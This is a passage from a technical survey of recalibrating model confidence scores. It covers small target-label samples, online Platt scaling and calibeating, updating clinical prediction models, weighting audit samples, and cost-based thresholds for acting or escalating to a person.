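|---|---|---|---|
| Source temperature | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 0.281 | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.26) |
| Source Platt | −0.052 (−0.149 to 0.005) | 0.371 | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.48) |
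| Source isotonic | −0.078 (−0.198 to −0.009) | 0.349 | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.46) |
| Pooled temperature | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 0.271 | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.37) |
| Source Platt with importance weights | −0.052 (−0.153 to 0.007) | 0.371 | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.49) |
| Source Platt with EM class-frequency correction | 0.023 (−0.050 to 0.088) | 0.439 | 0.49 (0.33 to 0.64) |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 0.254 | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.24) |
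| Platt, 16 target labels | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 0.257 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.31) |

The target temperature had the largest gain, but the intervals for the three temperature rows overlap heavily. A target-fitted map doesn't depend on the source, so its 448 transfers contain only 64 distinct results, one for each combination of judge and domain. A harm rate of 0.09 means that 6 of these 64 fits did harm. On Llama's answers, 3 of 64 did harm. The target temperature again had the largest gain there, 0.155 compared with 0.152 for the pooled temperature.

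These gains owe more to the judges' poor raw scores than to the 16 labels. The raw Brier score averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 obtained by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. The target temperature reduced it to 0.243 and the pooled temperature to 0.251. Most of the improvement therefore comes from moving nearly worthless scores towards 0.5, which hardly requires target labels.

Source-fitted Platt scaling did worse because its offset reflects the source's accuracy. In 20% of the source fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the scaling gave nearly every answer the same confidence, close to the source's accuracy. Importance weights didn't change this, for the reasons given earlier.

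The class-frequency correction was the only method that made the average Brier score worse. On Llama's answers, its harm rate was 0.59. When Afrin and Shihab constructed a true label shift, the same correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true class frequencies lowered it to 0.173. The real transfers changed the task as well as the share of correct answers, which violates the label-shift assumption. The correction also used only 16 unlabelled target scores, so sampling error may account for some of the harm.

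Target labels were more clearly useful for stronger judges, whose raw scores were better:

| Judges | Raw Brier score | Change with source Platt | Change with Platt on 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

In both rows the target fit brings the Brier score to about 0.18, well below the 0.25 from always predicting one half. It did no harm in any of Claude's eight domains. This is one judge with 24 test items per domain, so the result only suggests that 16 labels can improve scores that already contain useful information. A source-fitted map can do more damage to such scores, and its harm rate was 0.55 for the 7-to-9-billion group.

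### Fewer parameters and a fallback

The simplest way to get more from a few labels is to fit fewer parameters. With 16 labels, temperature scaling beat Platt scaling for the main judges on both sets of answers. The difference was especially large for log loss. On Qwen's answers, temperature scaling reduced log loss by 3.90, compared with 2.32 for Platt scaling.

One likely reason is that a small sample may contain only one kind of outcome. If 10% of the answers are correct, there is a 19% chance that 16 random labels include no correct answer. Platt scaling then pushes every confidence towards zero, so each later correct answer has a huge log loss. Temperature scaling limits this error because it can't move a confidence across one half. Fitting only an offset also uses one parameter, but it has the same problem as Platt scaling when all the labels agree.

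A second way is to shrink the target fit towards a source or pooled fit. For a single confidence level, the shrunk estimate is

(n × accuracy on the target labels + k × pooled estimate) / (n + k).

The pooled estimate counts as k extra labels. If the true accuracies of different tasks typically lie a distance τ from the pooled estimate, the best k is about a(1 − a) / τ². With an accuracy of 0.7 and τ = 0.1, k is 21. The typical errors, as root mean squares, are then:

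| Target labels | Pooled estimate alone | Target labels alone | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

Shrinkage helps most when the pooled and target estimates are about equally good, and by 400 labels it makes almost no difference. To shrink a temperature or a Platt map, you can add the pooled source cases to the target cases, with weights that sum to k. The audit tested pooled and target temperatures separately but did not combine them.

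The shrinkage strength k is hard to choose because τ is unknown and a single task has too few labels to estimate it. Li and Yang compared two solutions in simulations with 10 to 300 tasks and 8 to 256 labels per task. Choosing a correction separately for each task by cross-validation gave a median error about 2.5 times that of the best fixed method, and a maximum of 14.6 times. Choosing one correction for all tasks, based on the sum of their validation errors, reduced the median ratio to 1.05 and the maximum to 1.40. With many small tasks, it is therefore better to share the shrinkage strength across tasks as well as the pooled fit.

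With 300 tasks and 16 labels each, a flexible rising curve fitted to one task has a squared error on the order of 0.16. Pooling all 4,800 labels reduces the error in the shared shape to about 0.004, but estimating each task's own offset still adds up to about 0.06. These figures ignore constant factors, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. It makes sense to learn the shape of the curve from all tasks and use each task's own labels to estimate its offset.

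The fallback can also be a predicted correction. Thermometer predicts a temperature without target labels, and this temperature did better than one fitted on target labels until about thirty labels were available. This agrees with the rule above, though only roughly, since even the best temperature leaves some error. At 70% accuracy, an accuracy estimate from thirty labels has a standard error of 0.08, which is close to the ECE of 0.065 to 0.090 that Thermometer left in its tests. Fewer labels would be enough to beat a worse prediction.

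### Sample sizes for a whole curve

Estimating an entire recalibration curve takes more labels than estimating one number. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* analyses histogram binning with B bins that hold equal numbers of cases. Its squared error has two parts:

- noise within the bins, which grows like B / n
- lost detail, because all cases in a bin get the same confidence, which shrinks like 1 / B².

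With n labels, the best number of bins grows like n^(1/3), and the total squared error then falls like n^(−2/3). Reducing that error tenfold therefore takes about 32 times as many labels. A method with a fixed number of parameters, such as Platt scaling, needs only about ten times as many, provided the true curve has the assumed shape.

Under label shift, one can learn the curve on plentiful source data and use the target labels only to count the classes. The required number of target labels is then also proportional to 1/ε. The paper tests this in a simulation with 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels, in which the positive class falls from 50% to 10%. These are the mean squared errors:

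| Method | Calibration error | Lost detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins fitted on source | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| Bins fitted on target | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Class-frequency correction alone | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Source bins, then class-frequency correction | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The target bins were well calibrated but had the largest total error, because 100 labels allow only four or five bins. Combining the source bins with the correction cut the total error by a factor of about 15. However, label shift holds by design in the simulation, and the same paper notes that methods using only unlabelled target data achieve the same rate, so target labels are not essential when label shift holds. They matter most when label shift doesn't hold, but then the source curve may have the wrong shape.

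### Which cases to label

The labelled cases should normally be a random sample of the target. Labels only from user complaints, for example, would make the model look less accurate than it is. But a random sample can waste labels when one class is rare.

*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) tests recalibration on classifiers that detect emotions in text, using 25, 50 or 100 labelled items from each target dataset. On XED, about 50 random items worked nearly as well as the full development set. GoEmotions needed more items, because small samples often contained no example of the emotion. If an emotion appears in 3% of texts, 25 random items miss it 47% of the time, and 100 items miss it 5% of the time. When the sample was guaranteed to include texts with and without the emotion, 25 items were nearly enough.

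This guarantee relied on labels that the researchers already had. In practice, one can look for the rare class among high-scoring cases, but must then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 messages, and someone labels 25 of the flagged messages and 25 of the other 950. Each flagged label should have a weight of 2, and each of the others 38. Without these weights, the fitted offset would make the rare class look far too common.

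On a third dataset, BRIGHTER, more labels hardly reduced the remaining error, so sampling noise was not the main problem, and neither a new offset nor a Platt map was enough. If the error stops falling between 50 and 100 labels, a different map or a better model will probably help more than adding labels.

Two papers on models that return probabilities for user-written options support recalibrating with a small number of target labels. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reports that calibrating Jev on more than about 100 labels adds little, although it measures task scores instead of calibration error. *MedJev* (2026) compares recalibration with training a new model on 25 to 1,000 local medical records. Recalibration improved the probabilities with fewer labels than the new model needed. To rank patients as well as MedJev, the new model needed about 100 to 200 labels on three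 tasks and about 1,000 for hospital readmission. For deaths in hospital, it did not match MedJev even with 1,000. On some tasks, the new model ranked patients better than MedJev once it had enough labels, whereas recalibration can't improve ranking.

### A video probe with an ECE of 0.81

A large error can be easy to repair if it is nearly the same everywhere. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations as input, to estimate whether the video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. In the training data for this test, 69% of the video windows contained the evidence. They applied the probe unchanged to an outside benchmark, OVO-Bench, where only 13% of windows contained it.

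The probe still ranked the windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the benchmark itself. But its average score was 0.94, and it classified 99% of the windows as containing the evidence. Its ECE was 0.808, which equals the difference between the average score and the true share of windows with the evidence. Almost all the errors were therefore in one direction, and an offset could remove most of them. A class-frequency correction would not have been enough, because changing the frequency from 69% to 13% lowers a score of 0.94 only to about 0.51.

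Refitting only the offset on eight labelled videos raised accuracy from 13.8% to 86.5%. Each video supplied about 93 labelled windows, so the refit used roughly 750 labels. These are worth fewer than 750 independent labels because windows from the same video resemble one another. Ben-Ami and colleagues report this improvement only in accuracy, so it is unclear how far the ECE fell.

The repaired probe was also no more accurate than always answering "not yet", which is right 86.9% of the time. Even the best possible threshold reached only 86.8%. The labels stopped the probe from classifying nearly every window as sufficient, but its remaining use is in ranking windows, for example to choose which of several to answer from.

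Across twelve test settings, the benefit of refitting the threshold depended on how far the class frequencies had shifted. In seven settings, 13% to 29% of the windows contained the evidence, and the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Refitting with labels from eight videos closed 93% of this gap. In the other five, half the windows contained the evidence and the old threshold was within 0.8 points of the best, so refitting added more noise than it removed and lowered accuracy. Labelling a small random sample first can help show which situation applies. Twenty windows from different videos are usually enough to tell a frequency of 13% from one of 50%.

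## Updating the correction while a system is in service

The last section treated target labels as a single batch. In service, labels usually arrive a few at a time, after the system has already acted, and the target may keep changing. The online problem repeats these steps for every case:

1. The model gives the case a raw score.
2. The current recalibration map turns the score into a confidence.
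3. A person or the system acts on that confidence.
4. The outcome becomes known, perhaps much later.
5. The new label updates the map.

The map for each case can therefore use only the outcomes that arrived before it.

### How many recent cases to use

The simplest update refits the recalibration map on the latest n labelled cases. A larger n averages out more noise but includes more cases from before the shift.

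Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence, and its accuracy a, now about 72%, falls by r = 0.0005 per case. The average case in the window is about n/2 cases old, so the measured accuracy is too high by rn/2. Adding the sampling variance gives an expected squared error of

(rn / 2)² + a(1 − a) / n,

which is lowest when n = (2a(1 − a) / r²)^(1/3) ≈ 117.

| Window | Error from lag | Error from noise | Combined (root mean square) |
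|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 60 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 117 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| 300 | 0.075 | 0.026 | 0.079 |

A drift of five percentage points every 100 cases is fast. If accuracy fell ten times more slowly, the best window would be 544 cases, and the combined error would be 0.024. Nobody knows the rate of drift in advance, but the window length doesn't have to be exact. Halving the 117-case window raises the error only to about 0.06, and doubling it raises the error to about 0.065.

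### Online Platt scaling

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update the slope and offset of a Platt map after every label:

1. Start with slope a = 1 and offset b = 0, which leave the scores unchanged.
2. For each case, compute the logit z of the raw score and report p = σ(a·z + b).
3. When the outcome y arrives (1 or 0), compute the gradient of the log loss, (p − y) · (z, 1).
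4. Move a and b against the gradient. A 2 × 2 matrix that accumulates past gradients sets the size and direction of the step, so the steps shrink as labels build up.

Step 4 is a standard algorithm called the online Newton step. Suppose the first case has a raw score of 0.9 and the system uses the paper's settings. If the answer is wrong, the slope falls to 0.81 and the offset to −0.09, so the next raw score of 0.9 is corrected to 0.845. If the answer is right, the next raw score of 0.9 is corrected to 0.905.

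The guarantee concerns regret, the method's total log loss minus that of the best fixed Platt map chosen with hindsight. If raw scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99, then after T cases

regret ≤ 2(e^B + 10B) · log T + 1,

where B limits the size of the slope and offset in the comparison, √(a² + b²) ≤ B. For B = 2, the bound is 0.05 per case after 10,000 cases and 0.006 after 100,000. It holds for any sequence of inputs and outcomes, including one with drift.

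A guarantee of matching the best fixed map is weak when the best map changes over time. For example, if the best map for the first half of the year is the opposite of the best map for the second half, no fixed map does well over the whole year. Gupta and Ramdas leave algorithms that control regret on recent data to future work.

Their simulations nevertheless include large drifts. In one, the share of positive cases fell from 95% to 5% over 6,000 cases, while the distribution of inputs within each class stayed the same. The online map followed the change, as expected, because label shift between two classes requires only a new offset. In another, the inputs moved into a region where the original model's predictions were the reverse of the truth. The map's slope became negative, which flipped the predictions and restored high accuracy.

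They also sorted four public datasets to create drift. For example, they ordered 12,000 bank customers roughly by age, trained a random forest on the first 1,000, and used the next 1,000 to fit an ordinary Platt map for comparison. The online map had lower calibration error than the fixed one on all four datasets. But a Platt map refitted on all past labels every few hundred cases did almost as well. The online version had a clear advantage only in simulations, so a periodic refit may be enough when drift is slow.

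### Calibeating

A Platt map can have the wrong shape, and updating it won't fix that. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give a simple correction for any series of forecasts. It relies on splitting the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = refinement + calibration error.

Refinement is the average variance of the outcomes among cases with the same forecast. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. With hindsight, one could remove this error by replacing each forecast with that frequency. Calibeating does nearly as well without hindsight by computing the frequency from only the earlier cases with the same forecast.

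Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on even days, and a forecaster predicts a 75% chance of rain on odd days and 25% on even days. The refinement is 0, because each forecast value is always followed by the same outcome, but the calibration error is 0.25² = 0.0625. From day 3 on, calibeating replaces 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%, so every forecast is exactly right.

The corrected forecasts' Brier score is at most the original forecasts' refinement score plus a term that shrinks roughly like log T / T. This holds for any outcomes and any original forecasts. The originals need not be probabilities, because the method uses them only to sort cases into groups. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) therefore defines the guarantee for reference labels from an arbitrary set.

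Gupta and Ramdas apply this to their online Platt map, using ten bins. If the map gives a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 and past outcomes in that bin averaged 0.85, the system reports 0.85. The combination had the lowest calibration error in every experiment, with and without drift. Sharpness, a measure of how well the forecasts separate the outcomes, fell by only about 0.005 on the drifting datasets.

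The guarantee covers the whole record, so forecasts can still be miscalibrated for current cases. Suppose a bin has an accuracy of 0.9 for 1,000 cases and 0.6 for the next 250. The running average is (900 + 150) / 1,250 = 0.84, which matches the frequency over the whole record, but the next case has only a 60% chance of being right. Applying calibeating after an online Platt map helps, because the Platt map can move new cases into a lower bin. If calibeating is applied to a fixed model instead, one would need to average only recent cases and give up the guarantee.

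### A guarantee against any outcomes, and its cost in time

Calibeating in this form lowers the Brier score but doesn't guarantee calibration. No deterministic method can guarantee calibration against every sequence of outcomes. An adversary who sees each forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast is 0.5 or lower and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 0.5.

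Randomising gets around this. The forecaster draws at random between two neighbouring values, such as 0.65 and 0.75, and the adversary knows the odds but not the draw. Such a method can be calibrated without using the inputs at all, but it is then nearly useless. On historical rain data, Gupta and Ramdas found that one ended up forecasting the average frequency of rain. They therefore run a separate copy within each bin of the online Platt map, which keeps most of the model's information. With bins of width ε, the expected calibration error after T cases satisfies

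calibration error ≤ ε / 2 + 2 / (ε√T).

For ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Labelled cases | Guaranteed limit on calibration error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 |
| 160,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 |

At 100 labelled cases a day, reaching a guarantee of 0.10 takes more than four years. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many cases, even with the best bin width for each T. The simpler running average has no such guarantee but performed better in the experiments. Randomising is therefore mainly of interest where someone might manipulate the outcomes, which is rarely the case when the shift comes from changes in customers, staff or equipment.

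### Updating within groups

An online correction, like one fitted on a batch, can be right on average and wrong for particular groups. One simple form of online multicalibration keeps a separate running average for each combination of group memberships and confidence bin. Five overlapping yes/no groups have 32 combinations, which makes 320 cells with ten bins. After 10,000 labels, the average cell would have only about 31.

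A cheaper option is to let the slope and offset of one map depend on the group. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, simulated this with a minority group (20% of cases) and a majority group that drifted at different times. They used a calibration index for which zero is ideal:

| Treatment | Minority | Majority | Everyone |
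|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 1.371 | 0.612 | 0.910 |
| One online map | 0.590 | 0.176 | 0.301 |
| Online map that depends on the group | 0.498 | 0.233 | 0.241 |

Most of the gain came from updating the correction at all. The group-dependent map helped the minority but was slightly worse for the majority, probably because it has more parameters to learn. Each simulation had only 500 cases, and about 100 of the labels came from the minority.

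### What clinical models gained from updating

Hospitals have some of the longest records of predictions and outcomes, and these show that calibration can deteriorate while ranking stays about the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study by Davis and colleagues, who built several models to predict acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models, which included logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, on admissions from 2003 and followed them through 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

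The same paper gives a larger example, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, apparently because patients looked riskier on the model's inputs, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The inputs and scores alone would have suggested more deaths, so a correction made without labels could have gone in the wrong direction.

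Clinical papers compare three main kinds of update. An intercept update changes only the offset, a full recalibration changes the slope and offset, and a refit estimates the whole model again. Levy, Coppa and colleagues compared them in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), using data from COVID-19 patients admitted to a group of New York hospitals between March 2020 and May 2022. The models predicted 28-day survival, which rose from 77% among the earlier patients, whose data were used to build and first test the models, to 89% among the 25,677 later patients. The table shows the average gap between predicted and observed survival for the later patients.

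| Update | Original survival calculator | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| Offset only | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Slope and offset | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Refit | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

For the original calculator, updating the offset alone achieved 93% of the improvement from refitting, and updating both slope and offset achieved 98%. The raw error of 0.119 is close to the 12-point rise in survival, which suggests that nearly all of the error was in one direction. None of the updates improved the calculator's AUROC, which was 0.758 without updating and between 0.749 and 0.758 with it.

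Updating only the offset helps less when the slope is also wrong. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* tested a single update of an overfitted model that predicts three outcomes of early pregnancy. On later patients, the Brier score fell from 0.172 to 0.165 with new offsets, 0.158 with new slopes and offsets, and 0.157 with a refit. New offsets alone achieved 47% of the refit's improvement, and new slopes and offsets together achieved 93%.

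Refitting can also fail for lack of data. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, predicted death within a year of a lung transplant. They built a model on US transplants from 2007 to 2009 and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, using data from either the latest quarter or the latest eight. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope near 0 means the predictions are far too extreme.

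| Update | Brier score, one quarter | Slope, one quarter | Brier score, eight quarters | Slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Offset only | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Slope and offset | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, too few to estimate the model's 15 parameters. That was enough data to fit recalibration maps, which have only one or two parameters, and a longer window hardly changed their Brier scores. With eight quarters of data, refitting the model did only as well as recalibrating it.

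### Limiting the harm from an update

Feng and colleagues' method lets users limit in advance how much harm updating can do. It places a bell-shaped prior distribution on the slope and offset, centred on the initial fit. Each new label updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, and the reported confidence averages over it. The narrower the prior, the closer the map stays to the initial fit and the more slowly it adapts.

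Type I regret is the average increase in log loss compared with never updating. Type II regret compares the method with the best sequence of maps in hindsight, so it is large when the updates are too slow. Ignoring constants, the Type I bound for a map with d parameters and T cases is (d / T) · log(1 + T / d), which is 0.0017 for two parameters and 10,000 cases. In practice, the prior is chosen so that the bound is at most 5% of the original model's loss. A second version, MarBLR, allows the true slope and offset to jump occasionally. It adapts faster but has a weaker Type I bound.

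They tested both versions on 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system from June 2012 to December 2020, of which 2,756 led to a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They trained the original boosted-tree model on the first 2,500 admissions.

| Treatment | Calibration index | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 1.526 | 0.099 | 0.904 |
| Online map | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.906 |
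| Online map with jumps (MarBLR) | 0.450 | 0.079 | 0.907 |
| Model refitted every 270 admissions | 0.657 | 0.078 | 0.924 |
| Online combination of original and refitted models | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.924 |

MarBLR removed 71% of the miscalibration, compared with 57% for refitting the whole model. But refitting also improved the ranking, which the online maps barely changed. The original model was trained on only 92 positive cases, so more data could still improve it considerably. Combining the original and refitted models in one online logistic map gave the best calibration and log loss, and the map can shift weight back to the original if a refit goes wrong.

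The bound on harm applies only to the average over the whole period. In the simulations, the updated confidences were sometimes worse than the original ones early on, when there were few labels. The bound also does not limit harm to a minority group unless that group has its own map.

New labels can also be used to train the model instead of the calibration map. Using the same labels for both risks overfitting, because the model performs better on cases it has trained on. *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning* (Nikolaou, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that chooses whether to train the model or the map on each batch, based on how much each choice has recently improved the likelihood of the labels. The algorithm gave better probabilities than recalibrating at fixed intervals.

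None of these studies tests a deployed language model or agent, so their percentages may not carry over. For one thing, a provider can replace a language model overnight, and the old labels then describe a different model. Since the best temperature varies so much between models, it would be safer to start a new window of labels and use the old recalibration map only as a weak prior.

### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

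Every update adds noise, so frequent updates can do harm when nothing has changed. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left the calibration slope and intercept further from their ideal values than not updating at all. Updating only when an alarm signals a change avoids some of these updates.

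Levy and colleagues check a window of the latest 2,000 patients, move it forward by 500 at a time, and update when the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeds 0.03. With a death rate of 11%, the standard error of the observed rate in a window is 0.007, so noise alone would rarely trigger an update.

The drawback is the delay. If survival suddenly rises by 12 percentage points, the gap over the whole window reaches 0.03 once 500 of its 2,000 patients are new. An offset refitted on that window would correct only about a quarter of the change, because three quarters of the patients come from before it, so it makes sense to refit on a shorter window than the one used for the alarm. Some detectors choose the window automatically by comparing the errors in older and newer parts of the record and dropping the older part when the difference is too large to be chance.

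Letting a statistical test choose the kind of update is less reliable. Schnellinger and colleagues tried a procedure that chooses each quarter among no change, a new offset, a new slope and offset, and a full refit. It made 12 updates instead of 24, but five of them were refits on a single quarter of data. Its Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.113 for updating the offset every time.

Alarms based on AUROC can miss a loss of calibration. *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration deteriorated earlier and more than ranking did. Missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available often preceded the deterioration, and were more closely associated with it than changes in patients' demographics or in the event rate. These input problems can be detected without outcome data, so they are useful as early warnings,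 but they don't indicate how to change the recalibration map.

### Late labels and drifting class frequencies

If labels arrive d cases late, the lag error grows by r·d for any window, and more labels can't remove this increase. In the first example of this section, a delay of 200 cases adds 0.1, twice the total error without a delay.

Under label shift, unlabelled outputs can help in the meantime. One can rerun the earlier class-frequency correction on a moving window of recent cases, without waiting for outcomes. Take the classifier from that section, which picks class B for 90% of B cases and 10% of A cases, and suppose B's frequency is near 80% and drifts by 0.0005 per case. The best achievable errors in the estimated frequency are:

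| Data | Best window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels available at once | 109 | 0.047 |
| Labels 200 cases late | 53 | 0.126 |
| Unlabelled outputs available at once | 134 | 0.058 |

The estimate from unlabelled data is nearly as good as one from immediate labels and has less than half the error of one from late labels. But it is valid only under label shift, an assumption one can check when the late labels arrive.

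Delay also biases the labels when right and wrong answers take different amounts of time to confirm. Suppose a system handles 100 cases a day and gets 10 wrong. Customers confirm right answers the next day, but errors take a week to discover. After two weeks, there are about 1,260 confirmed right answers but only 70 known errors, so the error rate appears to be about 5% instead of 10%. The simplest fix is to exclude all cases less than a week old, even those that already have labels.

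Some evaluations ignore the delay before outcomes are known. In the lung transplant study, the update after each quarter used the one-year survival of patients who had received transplants in that quarter, which nobody would have known yet, so the results are somewhat optimistic. Accounting for the delay may worsen them only slightly, though, because updating the offset only every two years still gave a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.118 for never updating.

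### When people check only the doubtful cases

Many systems pass low-confidence cases to a person and handle the rest automatically. The person's decisions supply labels only for the low-confidence cases, so an error rate of 2% among the rest would produce the same labeled data as one of 30%. A Platt map fitted to those labels still gives probabilities for the high-confidence cases, but only by extrapolating.

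Randomly auditing some of the confident cases that a system handles automatically provides labels for estimating its error rate on them. If the system handles 10,000 such cases and a person checks each with a probability of 2%, the audit yields about 200 labels. If the true error rate is 10%, the estimate's standard error is about 2 percentage points.

Combining these labels with the others requires weights, as with the flagged messages in the last section. Suppose the system also sends 2,000 doubtful cases to people, who find 800 errors, while the audit finds 20 errors in 200 cases. Each audited case has a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50, so the estimated overall error rate is

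(50 × 20 + 800) / (50 × 200 + 2,000) = 15%.

Without weights, the estimate would be 820 / 2,200 = 37%. The audit must select cases at random, with probabilities set in advance. If staff choose cases that look suspicious, nobody knows the right weights.

The probability of auditing a case can vary with the model's confidence. For example, one can audit 5% of the cases just above the threshold and 1% of the most confident ones, and weight the audited cases by 20 and 100 respectively. Rare errors need larger audits, because if the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no errors.

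The share of cases audited also limits how quickly the map can follow drift. Suppose the error rate starts near 10% and changes by five percentage points over 10,000 cases. If the audit labels 2% of cases, the best window for estimating the error rate is about 142 labels, which take about 7,100 cases to collect. The estimate is then typically off by three percentage points. If the error rate changed ten times as fast, a 2% audit would be too slow to follow it closely.

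### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital model predicts a 40% risk of readmission for a group of patients. Nurses call everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and the calls prevent half of these readmissions, so the observed rate is 20%. The online map lowers the predicted risk to 20%, which is below the threshold, so the calls stop. The next month, 40% of the patients return and the map raises the predicted risk again. Each update fits the previous month's outcomes but is wrong about the next month's because it changes whether the nurses call.

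*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* predicts a milder version of this problem for T-MACS, a diagnostic model. Using the model changes the mix of patients and how its inputs relate to patients' outcomes, which may make it less accurate.

The first step is to decide what the confidence should mean. To choose whom to call, the hospital needs to know each patient's risk without a call. Estimating that risk requires some patients whose care the prediction didn't affect. Feng and colleagues suggest either withholding the prediction for a random subset of patients or using causal inference to estimate what would have happened without it. If the hospital withheld it for 5% of 1,000 such patients, it could use the 50 outcomes to estimate the risk without a call, with a standard error of 0.07. But about ten of those 50 patients would return when a call would have kept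 them at home, and in emergency care, withholding a useful prediction could lead to deaths.

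## What recalibration changes in decisions to act or escalate

Systems often act on an answer if its confidence is at or above a threshold, and otherwise hand the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and risk is the share of those cases that it gets wrong. Recalibration lets the threshold be read as a probability of being correct, but most recalibration maps don't make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

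### From costs to a threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Let E be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and R the cost of a review, and suppose that acting on a right answer costs nothing. If an answer is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) · E on average, so it is cheaper than a review when

(1 − p) · E < R, or p > 1 − R / E.

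If an error costs $40 and a review costs $10, the threshold is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong, a review costs 10 + 0.05 × 40 = $12 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.70.

The formula needs the true probability. If every confidence is 0.15 too high, a threshold of 0.75 lets through answers with only a 60% chance of being right. Acting on those costs $16 on average, when a review would have cost $10. If the confidences are too low, people review cases that the system could have handled more cheaply.

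### Why the ranking stays the same

Suppose an overconfident model answers 100 cases. For each row, the last two columns show the coverage and risk if the system acts on the cases in that row and all rows above it.

| Raw confidence | Corrected confidence | Cases | Right answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 80% | 24% |
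| 0.85 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 100% | 29% |

With the raw confidences and a threshold of 0.75, the system acts on everything and makes 29 errors, which cost $1,160. Reviewing every case would have cost $1,000. With the corrected confidences, it acts on the first 50 cases and sends the rest for review, for a total cost of $900. But raising the threshold on the raw confidences to 0.95 would have selected the same 50 cases.

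This holds for any strictly increasing map g, as Shen proves:

1. For any threshold t, a raw confidence c is at least t exactly when g(c) is at least g(t).
2. The threshold t on the raw confidences and the threshold g(t) on the corrected ones therefore select the same cases.
3. Every threshold on the corrected confidences also matches some threshold on the raw ones, so the map creates no new selections.
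4. Coverage and risk depend only on which cases the system handles, so the achievable pairs of coverage and risk are the same before and after the correction.

AUROC doesn't change either, because it depends only on the ranking. In the example, a perfect ranking would put all 71 right answers first, leaving 29 reviews at a cost of $290. No strictly increasing map can achieve any of this further saving.

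If you choose a threshold by counting errors on labelled target cases, a strictly increasing recalibration map makes no difference to the decisions. Recalibration is useful when you want to compute the threshold from costs, adjust it when the costs change, or use one threshold for several tasks. Similarly, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing correction to a judge's scores never changes which of several answers to a prompt is chosen as the best.

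### Corrections that do change the ranking

Several of the methods in earlier sections are not strictly increasing maps of the original confidence:

| Correction | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling with one confidence per answer, or Platt scaling with a positive slope | None |
| Importance weighting | None of its own, since it only changes how the map is fitted |
| Temperature scaling with several classes | Usually small changes |
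| Isotonic regression | Ties between cases that had different scores |
| Class-frequency correction | Cases predicted to be in a class that became more common move up |
| Multicalibration, or a temperature predicted for each input | Cases from different groups can change places |
| Agreement over many samples, ensembles or retraining | A new score with its own ranking |

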